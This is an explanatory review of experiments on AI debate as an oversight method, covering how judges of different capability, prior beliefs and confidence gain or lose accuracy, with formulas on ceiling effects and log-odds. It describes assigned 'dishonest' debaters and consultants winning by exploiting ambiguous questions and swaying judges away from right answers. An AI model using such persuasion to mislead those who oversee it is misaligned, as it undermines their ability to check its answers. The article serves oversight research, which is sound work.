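The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. Six of the 12 involved ambiguous questions, where the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer. Two came from obviously poor arguments for the right answer, and two from an inattentive judge that let the dishonest debater narrow its focus. In theiremaining two cases, the judge made a logical error in one and needed outside information to settle the other.

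When Khan and colleagues' human judges reached a wrong verdict, by contrast, the usual cause was a debater that chose its quotations badly. On the logic task, the debaters often made the decisive point but the judge overlooked it. The sample is small and covers two of the nine tasks, but it suggests that debate can fail in this way even with a capable judge.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters. They ran one-round debates between Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one of which chose the best of four drafts. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the judge. The researchers used the wins and losses to give each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. On hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. The researchers suggest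 that the judge depended on the debaters for information only when the text was hidden.

All the debaters did better when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, especially on shared-information tasks. That is encouraging for debate, but unlike in Khan and colleagues' study, this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive.

### When the stronger model picks its own side

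Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with a new protocol, open debate, in which one model defends the answer it would choose and an opponent defends the other. They think open debate is closer to how people might use debate to train a model. As with open consultancy, they reused existing transcripts.

Judges agreed with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. On hidden-text tasks, they were also more accurate in open consultancy. On shared-information tasks, weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy, while the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both.

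The study's results depend on what debate is compared with. Debate always beat assigned consultancy, while its gain over direct answering rose and then fell as judges became more capable. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate started out behind open consultancy but was roughly level with it for the strongest judge.

The overall scores obscure a trade-off between open consultancy, where nobody argues against the model, and open debate. Judges did somewhat better in open consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer, but much better in open debate when it had chosen the wrong one. In open consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes.

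How the trade-off affects the average depends on how often the stronger model is right. Let *r* be the share of questions on which it chooses the right answer. Suppose that adding an opponent costs the judge *c* points of accuracy on those questions and gains it *g* points on the rest. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *r*)*g* − *rc*

With *r* at 0.84, as on the shared-information tasks, *g* must be more than 5.25 times *c* for open debate to have the higher average. On the hidden-text tasks, where the model was right 88% of the time, *g* must be more than 7.3 times *c*. If the model were right only half the time, any *g* larger than *c* would be enough. Open debate can therefore have the lower average even if it is much better at catching errors, because there are few errors to catch.

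Wrong answers were also harder to catch in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. The researchers think this is because the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average. An assigned consultant also has to defend wrong answers to easy questions, where the judge can more easily see the mistake.

### Earlier tests without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried debate on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw before settling on QuALITY, and they report the results in an appendix. GPT-4 argued for both answers and judged the debates on ten public question sets. Debate did worse than a single model working alone on all of them except TruthfulQA.

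For each set of questions, they compared debate with the best score from several ways of prompting a single model, including showing it worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. This makes the comparison less favourable to debate than the one Kenton and colleagues made, but in both, a model gained little from judging copies of itself when they all had the same information.

Debate still fell short of the single model, even though debaters often could not build a plausible case for the wrong answer on subjects such as those in MMLU. They would concede or admit the errors in their own solutions, probably because developers had trained them to be honest. Such concessions make the judge's task easy and raise its score, which should also have helped debate.

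GPT-4 had scored above 70% on all ten sets without help, so the researchers wondered whether debate would do better on harder questions. They tried GPQA, on which the model scored below 40% even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They got the impression that the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case, and so didn't help the judge. They report no scores for this attempt, so it is a weak test of the idea.

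They also tried a judge weaker than the debaters. Claude 2 read debates between copies of GPT-4, and on tasks such as MMLU it did no better than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with newer models. Kenton and colleagues found a small gain with GPT-3.5 as the judge, so a weaker judge can sometimes benefit on such tasks, but neither study found a large improvement.

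### Is the stronger model simply hard to beat?

On a harsher reading, Kenton and colleagues' results show only how hard it is to beat OpenTrust, the policy of always believing the stronger model. That model, Gemini Pro 1.5, was right on most questions, and nobody had reason to think it was trying to deceive the judge. The policy would fail if the model were dishonest.

The objection applies mainly to the open protocols. In an assigned debate, a copy of Gemini Pro 1.5 defends each answer, so the judge cannot simply defer to the model because it does not know which answer the model would choose. Deference also does not explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse as a judge than when answering alone, since it would have been deferring to its own answer.

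Even when the model is honest, a judge could do better than always trusting it. Gemini Pro 1.5 was wrong on 16% of the shared-information questions, so a judge that caught some of those mistakes without rejecting many right answers would be more accurate than one that always accepted the model's answer. Debate is supposed to make that possible. In open debate, judches caught many more of the model's mistakes than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Kenton and colleagues describe the results as mixed in their abstract, and the results don't rule out improving on trust.

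The researchers also stress that they only prompted existing models to debate and did not train them to do it. In theory, debate leads to accurate verdicts once the debaters have been trained to play the game as well as they can. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues accept that a clear win over direct answering would be strong evidence for debate, and that debate did not achieve this on the shared-information tasks.

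They suggest that the judges' training may be part of the reason. Developers tune models to answer questions and choose between tuning methods partly by how well the models do on question sets like these. Users also mostly ask models questions. Judging a debate is a less familiar task, so models may be better prepared to answer directly. If so, a model could become much better at answering alone without improving as much at judging, and the gain from debate would shrink even if the debates stayed as informative as before.

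They propose to fix this by training judges on debates. Khan and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected. When they trained it to give only the correct answer, it judged as accurately as Claude 2.1 did without such training. When they also trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning, it got worse. The first result supports the idea that models can learn to judge with modest training. However, the judge could not see the story, so the result does not show whether a trained judge would also gain from debate when it has the same information as the debaters.

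## Do judges who start with the right belief gain less from debate?

If debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%, it may have corrected ten wrong answers in every hundred, or corrected 25 and made 15 right answers wrong. To tell these apart, researchers must ask judges for an answer both before and after the arguments. In the studies that did so, people who started out confident gained less from debate than those who were unsure. People who began with the right general belief gained less in one study and just as much in another. Model judges showed no consistent pattern, and the weakest of them lost the most.

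### Recording a belief before the debate

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of more specific statements that follow from them. For example, one general question asks whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and a related specific question asks what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer is that it banned them, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false answer. The human judges' general and specific answers matched about 67% of the time.

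Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Each debater had to argue from the general belief that went with its statement. The researchers feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and differ only in wording. Judges gave a specific answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, read the debate, and then answered again.

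Because the same judge answers the same question twice, this design needs fewer judges than a comparison of separate groups. The usual test, McNemar's, ignores judges whose answer stayed the same and compares how many switched towards the truth with how many switched away from it. One drawback is that, with two options, about half of the judges who know nothing will be right at first by luck. Another is that stating an answer may make a judge more likely to defend it.

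The starting belief used to divide the judges also matters. Judges who already have the specific answer right can only keep it or lose it, so they can't gain as a group. Dividing judges by general belief or by confidence is more informative, because each group then includes some people who are right about the specific question and some who are wrong.

### People with true and false general beliefs

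In the main human experiment, 92 people each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than debate readers reported.

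The comparison between the two protocols is weaker evidence than the comparison within the debate group. The consultancy group started ten points higher, and with groups this small, chance could explain the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%.

People who started with a false general belief improved by 24 points, from 20% to 44%, while those who started with a true one improved by 9 points, from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own. Compared with consultancy, debate led to higher final accuracy by a similar amount for both groups. The difference was 12 points for people with true beliefs and 10 points for people with false ones.

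Two more groups read debates under the same conditions, then discussed them with either other people or two models. After reading the debates but before discussing them, the groups' accuracy had risen by 11 points and 4 points, so the 16-point rise in the main experiment is the largest of three estimates. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, based on the counts implied by the published percentages.

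| General belief at the start | People | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 | 14 of 117 |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 | 11 of 40 |

Judges with true general beliefs gained about 6 points from debate, and the others gained about 16. Those with true beliefs gained less because fewer of them had the specific answer wrong to begin with. When they did have it wrong, they corrected it slightly more often than the others did (38% against 33%), and when they had it right, they abandoned it less often (12% against 28%).

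The overall gain therefore depends on the share of people who hold the true general belief. Carro and colleagues kept the two groups roughly equal in size, in some cases by randomly discarding responses from the larger one. If nine in ten people held the true general belief, the pooled figures would imply an overall gain of under 7 points instead of 10.

Confidence before the debate showed the same pattern, but weakly. People who were less sure gained about 4 points more than people who were surer, wherever the researchers drew the line between them, but none of these differences was significant (all p > 0.15). Confidence after the debate was more informative. In the pooled sample, 75% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all judgements, though only about a quarter of judgements reached that level of confidence.

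In another experiment, 89 people answered a question after the debate about a different subtopic from the one debated. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among people with false general beliefs and fell from 73% to 71% among those with true beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is thin, because the first and second questions differed and the overall final accuracy of 58% was not significantly better than guessing.

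The researchers also tried to make the judge more capable by combining people's answers. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took the majority answer in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, it rose from 46% to 65%. Under majority vote, accuracy rose by 17 points in groups where most members held the true general belief and by 22 points in the others. Letting people talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, but it made them more confident.

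### Model judges with no planted belief

Carro and colleagues then had eight models judge the debates. Each debate appeared twice, with the order of the two sides reversed the second time. The table lists the judges by how much their accuracy changed.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 0.16 |
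| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | below 0.01 |

The three small models at the bottom all got worse with debate, and Gemma-3-4B, the smallest, ended up slightly below chance. Only Gemma-3-4B's loss was significant, but the other two changed in the same direction, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found with Gemma 7B. If debate simply helped less as judges became more capable, these three models should have gained the most, because they had the most mistakes to correct and the debater was much stronger than they were.

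Much of the small models' loss of accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% when the debater with the right answer came first, which was better than before the debate, and 42% when that debater came second. Gemma-3-4B scored 68% and 27%, both below its accuracy before the debate. These judges tended to side with whichever case they read first, so their average scores reflect whether a small model can compare two arguments more than how good the arguments were.

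Knowing more at the start doesn't explain the differences among the larger models either. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began within half a point of each other, but GPT-5.2 gained nearly 6 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than 6. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and changed two right answers to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only five of its 28 wrong answers and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones. The two models had about equal room to improve and read the same debates, so they must have used the arguments differently.

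The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash looks more like the comparison between the two groups of people. Gemini 3 Flash corrected six of its 14 wrong answers, the same share (43%) as GPT-5.2, and changed no right answers to wrong ones. It gained less than GPT-5.2 only because it started with fewer wrong answers.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately less capable than the debater, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with this account, since it is later and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 but was the only judge to gain significantly. People are also an exception, since they were presumably further below the debater than the small models were and still gained. The researchers call the interpretation tentative because they did not vary the capability gap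 directly.

Human judges gained the most from debate in the main experiment, but their final accuracy was 58%. The five larger models gained nothing from debate, and each scored well above 58% without help.

### Planting a belief in the judge

Models already answered most of the questions correctly, so few judges started out wrong. To get a more even split between right and wrong starting answers, Carro and colleagues put a general belief, either true or false, in the judge's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They told the judge to answer sincerely from that point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Judges given a false belief got most of the specific questions wrong at first.

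| Judge and protocol | True belief planted | False belief planted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

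Consultancy pulled Claude Sonnet 4 towards 50% from both directions. This is what happens when a judge sometimes gives way to a lone speaker, whatever it believed before. The consultant is right half the time, so each answer the judge takes from it has an even chance of being right. If the judge started with accuracy *a* and adopted the consultant's answer on a share *d* of questions, then

accuracy after consultancy = (1 − *d*)*a* + ½*d*

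The fall from 92% to 75% corresponds to *d* = 0.40, and the rise from 11% to 21% corresponds to *d* = 0.26. The judge with the false belief improved only because it started so far below chance, not because it got better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

In a debate the judge chooses between two speakers, one of whom argues from the belief the researchers planted. In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater with the false answer tells the judge that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. That argument gives a judge instructed to believe that such aircraft were never built a reason to keep believing it and a reply to the other side. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its planted belief after a debate and away from it after consultancy.

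The shift after debates was small, and neither the 2-point rise nor the 5-point fall was significant. The shift was larger when the second question concerned a different subtopic, with a rise of 8 points for the true belief and a fall of 9 for the false one. Both changes were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. Carro and colleagues also saw shifts in the same direction at the debate stage of all seven of their experiments with panels of model judges. Those experiments reused the same debates, and most used Claude Sonnet 4 again, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent experiments would be.

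The average for Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed, from 52% to 51%, because the two shifts cancelled out. The average alone would wrongly suggest that debate had no effect.

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, gaining 13 points with a true belief and losing 11 with a false one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved whichever belief they were given. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17 points with a false belief and 3 with a true one, which looks like the human result. So among these five models, starting with the right belief went with a smaller gain for some and a much better result for others.

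The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the judge to hold a view and also to give it up for good reasons, and a model that follows the first instruction more closely will seem stubborn. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the movement may reflect how models trade off these instructions. The drop in judges' confidence gives this explanation some support. Confidence fell after the debate for every model and both beliefs, even when the judge's answers had moved closer to the belief it was given, whereas someone who had found new reasons for a belief would normally become more confident in it.

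With the small models, the researchers also tried giving the judge a character and holding its internal activity within a range typical of characters such as a research scientist or a person afraid of flying. No method made debate helpful on average. The clearest failure was Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 45% of questions correctly before the debate and 14% after it when the system prompt alone was used to plant a false belief.

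Panels of model judges didn't solve the problem. Majority voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy after the debate by 3 points, which was not a significant difference, and seven copies did no better than three. When the copies had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not it was right. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and characters, discussion raised accuracy from 58% after the debate to 64%. It is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of characters made the difference.

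### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

The people in Carro and colleagues' experiments had weak opinions about unfamiliar subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. That claim is true, but a person who strongly favours masks might be inclined to reject it.

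GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages that the judges did not see, including unreliable pages that supported the false side. Judges could question the models between rounds.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

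Both groups gained 7 points from debate compared with their own first answers. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges but only 5 for sceptics, which was not significant. The leads differed entirely because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better.

Sceptics seem to have gained less from debate because they were harder for a dishonest consultant to mislead. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges abandoned the right answer in about 60% of sessions, and sceptics in about 39%. Khan and colleagues' human judges were also harder for a single speaker to sway, which shrank debate's lead over consultancy. Whether sceptics gained less from debate is still uncertain, because a statistical test of whether belief changed the effect of the protocol was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

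Judges' initial confidence made a clearer difference to how much they gained from debate than their initial belief did. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong at three levels of confidence. We can calculate the gain over the first answer from these rates and the final scores.

| Confidence before debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy after debate | Implied gain over first answer | Lead over consultancy |
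|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 62% | 12% | 77% | about 20 points | 20 points |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50% | 20% | 67% | about 11 points | 10 points |
| Strong (70–100) | 33% | 13% | 71% | about 1 point | 7 points |

Confident judges gained almost nothing from debate. They started with higher accuracy, about 70% compared with 56% or 57% for the others, so they had somewhat fewer mistakes to correct. But they also changed their minds less often when they were wrong. The people with true general beliefs in Carro and colleagues' experiments did not resist correction in this way. The low-confidence figures come from only about 30 debates, and the researchers did not test whether the gains differed between the three confidence levels.

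Debate's lead over consultancy may also have been inflated because the debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. However, the two sets of sessions began at similar accuracy. The problem also matters less for the split by confidence, where each judge's first answer is the baseline.

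Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the same claims. GPT-4o reached 69.8% after debates between copies of itself, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and weaker model, did about as well at 70.7%. Debate's lead over consultancy was 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest for any judge in the study.

Qwen2.5-7B's 19-point lead is over consultancy, while the same model's loss of nearly 10 points in Carro and colleagues' table is relative to its first answers, so both results can be true. Its consultancy score was about 52%, barely better than that of a judge who believes every consultant. A weak judge can easily do much better with two speakers than with one and still do worse than if it had trusted its first answer.

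GPT-4o was more accurate when the researchers asked it to judge as one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics and views on COVID-19. In these roles it scored 77% to 79% after debates, compared with 70% for the participants themselves. Some of the roles included sceptical views, but these did not stop the model from learning from a debate.

The researchers repeated the model experiments with claims about climate change to check that the results were not specific to COVID-19. No people judged these claims, so the repeated experiments cannot show how human beliefs about climate affect the gain from debate. The climate set had 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge who called everything true would have been right about 80% of the time.

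### When people know which answer the model favours

A judge may also start with a belief about the model. A judge who has seen the model's answer and knows the model is usually right has a reason to accept the answer before hearing any argument. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people in this position. Neither used a full debate, but the first came close.

In that experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 about the question, and gave a new probability. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer was right on three of the four questions. Before the chat, half the participants read a case for each answer, much as in double consultancy.

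Reading the two opposing cases did not significantly raise people's overall final accuracy, which was 73% with the cases and 69% without them. The model alone scored 75%. But the cases did make people less ready to follow the model. Someone who began 50% sure of the model's answer would on average have ended about 74% sure after reading both cases, and about 83% sure without them. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both cases were more accurate (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

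Kenton and colleagues' AI judges also caught more mistakes when an opponent argued against the model, but lost some accuracy when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss.

Across the whole experiment, people were right in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that was wrong but consistent.

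The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, gave another probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The lists did not help, since both groups were right on about 74% of questions, close to GPT-4's own 75%.

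After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even on questions it got wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They think people who found support for any of GPT-4's claims took it as support for its conclusion.

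But the bias may not have reduced accuracy much. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also scored 73%. If seeing the answers had badly misled the main group, those ten should have done better. But ten people are too few to settle the matter, and they included both the two most accurate people in the experiment and two of the least accurate. The easily found web pages may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

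### Right beliefs and real expertise

These studies grouped people by what they already believed or how sure they were, rather than randomly assigning expertise. Neither prior belief nor confidence is a good measure of how well informed someone is.

Carro and colleagues picked subjects that few people know about, so many of those with true general beliefs were probably guessing. In the main debate experiment, people with true beliefs started out less confident than people with false beliefs (55 compared with 61). In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges were only about 2 points more accurate than sceptics before the debates. The two groups disagreed about the pandemic but knew similarly little about the specific claims, so we can learn almost nothing about experts from their equal gains from debate.

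Confidence is a somewhat better guide, since confident judges in that study were more often right. But a judge may be confident because they know the subject, because they dislike changing their mind, or because the question is easy. Each would reduce the gain from debate for a different reason, and the data cannot separate them.

Recchia and colleagues came closest to measuring expertise directly. In their second experiment, they asked participants about their experience in medicine, law and invented languages, and none of it predicted how much probability they gave to the right answer. In their first experiment, people with better number skills were slightly more accurate. Neither finding shows whether people with more experience or better number skills gained more or less from seeing both sides.

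The planted beliefs are the only starting beliefs that researchers controlled. Because they tested the same model with a true belief and with a false one, differences in ability can't explain why the results diverged. But they changed only the model's instructions, not its knowledge, so a model told that supersonic aircraft never existed had still learned about Concorde.

Researchers could test this directly by taking people with no background in a subject, giving a random half of them a short course in it, and showing everyone the same debates. If the trained half gained less, and especially if debate corrected a smaller share of their mistakes, that would be good evidence that knowledge itself reduces the value of debate.

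## Is the shrinking only a ceiling effect?

Part of the shrinking is probably a ceiling effect. When Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, debate's lead was 22 points for a model judge and only 10 for people, but debate removed almost the same share of mistakes for both. A ceiling doesn't explain every result, though, because some capable judges did worse with debate, and others gained almost nothing despite having many mistakes left to correct.

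Suppose debate always corrects half of a judge's mistakes and never changes its right answers. A judge who scores 50% under the baseline then rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points. A judge who starts at 90% rises to 95%, a gain of 5 points. Debate corrects the same share of mistakes for both judges, but the better judge starts with a fifth as many.

### Two corrections

One correction is to work out what share of the baseline mistakes debate removes. With both scores in per cent,

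share of mistakes removed = (debate − baseline) ÷ (100 − baseline)

In the example, this gives 50% for both judges. Khan and colleagues report the performance gap recovered, which uses the same formula but replaces 100 with the judge's own score after reading the story.

Lucky guesses don't affect the result. If a judge knows some answers and guesses the rest from two options, the number of answers it doesn't know is twice its number of mistakes. Counting unknown answers instead of mistakes doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the share stays the same.

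The other correction uses the odds of a right answer, which are 3 to 1 for a judge who is right 75% of the time:

gain in log-odds = ln[debate ÷ (100 − debate)] − ln[baseline ÷ (100 − baseline)]

Measuring the advantage in log-odds makes sense if a debate works like evidence of a fixed strength. By Bayes' rule, such evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start, so it adds a constant to the log-odds. For example, tripling the odds takes one judge from 50% to 75% and another from 90% to about 96%.

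The table applies both corrections to the main results of Khan and colleagues.

| Judge | Baseline | Baseline to debate | Gain in points | Mistakes removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy | 54% → 76% | 22 | 48% | 0.99 |
| People | Consultancy | 78% → 88% | 10 | 45% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Direct answering | 48% → 76% | 28 | 54% | 1.23 |
| People | Direct answering | 60% → 88% | 28 | 70% | 1.59 |

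Compared with direct answering, debate raises accuracy by the same number of points for people and for the model, but people benefit more when the gain is measured as the share of mistakes removed or in log-odds. The human score without help is the least reliable of these figures, but it would have had to be 74% for debate to remove the same share of mistakes for both, or 68% for the gains in log-odds to be equal.

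Against consultancy, the corrections disagree. The share of mistakes removed is almost the same for people and the model, but the gain in log-odds is about a quarter smaller for people. Splitting the log-odds gain into two parts shows why:

gain in log-odds = ln(debate ÷ baseline) + ln[(100 − baseline) ÷ (100 − debate)]

The last part depends only on the share of mistakes removed, and is 0.65 for the model and 0.61 for people. The other part measures the growth in right answers. It is 0.34 for the model, whose accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, and 0.12 for people, who were already right 78% of the time. The gain in log-odds therefore includes the model's larger growth in right answers, which the share of mistakes removed leaves out.

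Which correction is better depends on how debate works. The share of mistakes removed is the natural measure if debate mainly exposes mistakes and rarely disturbs right answers, while log-odds are better if debate shifts a judge's beliefs by a fixed amount. There are too few data to tell which is the case. With 47 questions, the standard error on the model's log-odds gain is roughly 0.4, so the difference of 0.27 between the model and people could easily be chance. After either correction, there is little evidence that the more capable judges in this comparison benefited less from debate.

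Neither correction helps if the baseline is artificially low. Elasky and colleagues found that they had prompted the judge to be much more suspicious of the proposer's answer than they had prompted the critic to be, which lowered the score for consultancy. When they simplified the judge's prompt, debate's lead with a 35-billion-parameter judge shrank to 0.073 in macro-F1. Debate scores stayed within 0.014 of each other across the combinations of prompt and judge size they tried, while consultancy scores varied more. A shrinking gain can therefore come from a better baseline even when debate is far from a ceiling.

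### When the highest possible score is below 100%

Both corrections assume that a perfect judge would score 100%. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, a perfect judge loses marks on them. Suppose that a share *e* of the questions have the wrong answer marked as right, and that a judge is truly right on a share *q* of all questions, mislabelled or not. Then

measured accuracy = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*

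If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong at random, the highest possible score is 1 − *e*, and every gain is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 4% of the labels wrong, a true gain of 25 points is measured as 23. Because the factor is the same for every judge, random label errors don't by themselves make the gain fall as judges improve.

They do distort the share of mistakes removed, because they count as mistakes that debate failed to correct. The distortion is largest for the best judges, who make few real mistakes. Replacing 100 in the formula with the true ceiling removes the distortion completely.

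*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of the ceiling for the stories used in many debate experiments. Three new readers answered each of 367 questions with the text in front of them. Their majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the harder half. The readers marked 98.5% of questions as answerable and unambiguous. When the researchers built the dataset, the question writer's answer differed from the majority answer on about 4% of questions.

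The ceiling in the debate experiments is higher than these figures suggest. Careful readers also make mistakes, so not every disagreement is a label error. Pang and colleagues' readers also chose from four answers instead of two. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and whose writer agreed with the official answer. They treat 89% as a lower bound on what people with the story would score.

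The next table shows how the assumed ceiling changes the comparison with consultancy.

| Assumed ceiling | Mistakes removed, GPT-4-Turbo | Mistakes removed, people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 45% |
| 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 52% | 56% |
| 93.5% | 56% | 65% |
| 89.1% | 63% | 90% |

If 2% of the labels were wrong, debate would remove exactly half of the avoidable mistakes for both kinds of judge. If more were wrong, it would remove a larger share for people than for models. Measured in log-odds, the gains would match only if about 7% of the labels were wrong, which is unlikely after such strict filtering.

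Debate may also have a lower accuracy ceiling than the questions themselves allow. Khan and colleagues examined their human judges' mistakes in debate and found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them and required a large inference or a guess beyond the text in 14%. One mistake could have both causes, so together they affected between 26% and 40% of the mistakes, or three to five percentage points of the 12% overall error rate. If none of those mistakes was avoidable, debates in this format could not have raised accuracy above about 95% to 97%. The pooled verdicts of several people came close to that limit, at 95% to 98%.

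Ambiguous questions may hurt debate more than direct answering. In some of Kenton and colleagues' TruthfulQA debates, the debater with the wrong answer won by exploiting an ambiguous question. A judge working alone might have taken the question in its ordinary sense and answered correctly. Debate's score could then stop rising while the score for direct answering kept rising. This can't be the main problem on PrOntoQA, the logic task, because the right answer there follows from formal rules.

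### What a ceiling can't explain

A ceiling can shrink debate's gain to zero but can't turn it into a loss, and neither correction can turn a loss into a gain. In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate lowered Gemini Pro 1.5's accuracy when it judged copies of itself, although it had about 16 points of room to improve. Gemma 7B, which had the most room to improve, also lost accuracy.

For a judge to lose accuracy, debate must spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. If the judge's baseline accuracy is *a*, and debate corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, then

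gain of debate = *r*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

In a pure ceiling effect, debate spoils no right answers, so *s* is zero. If *s* is above zero, debate lowers the accuracy of any judge whose starting accuracy *a* is greater than *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*). For example, suppose debate corrects 40% of wrong answers (*r*) and spoils 10% of right ones (*s*). A judge who starts at 60% accuracy gains 10 points, one who starts at 80% gains nothing, and one who starts at 90% loses 5 points.

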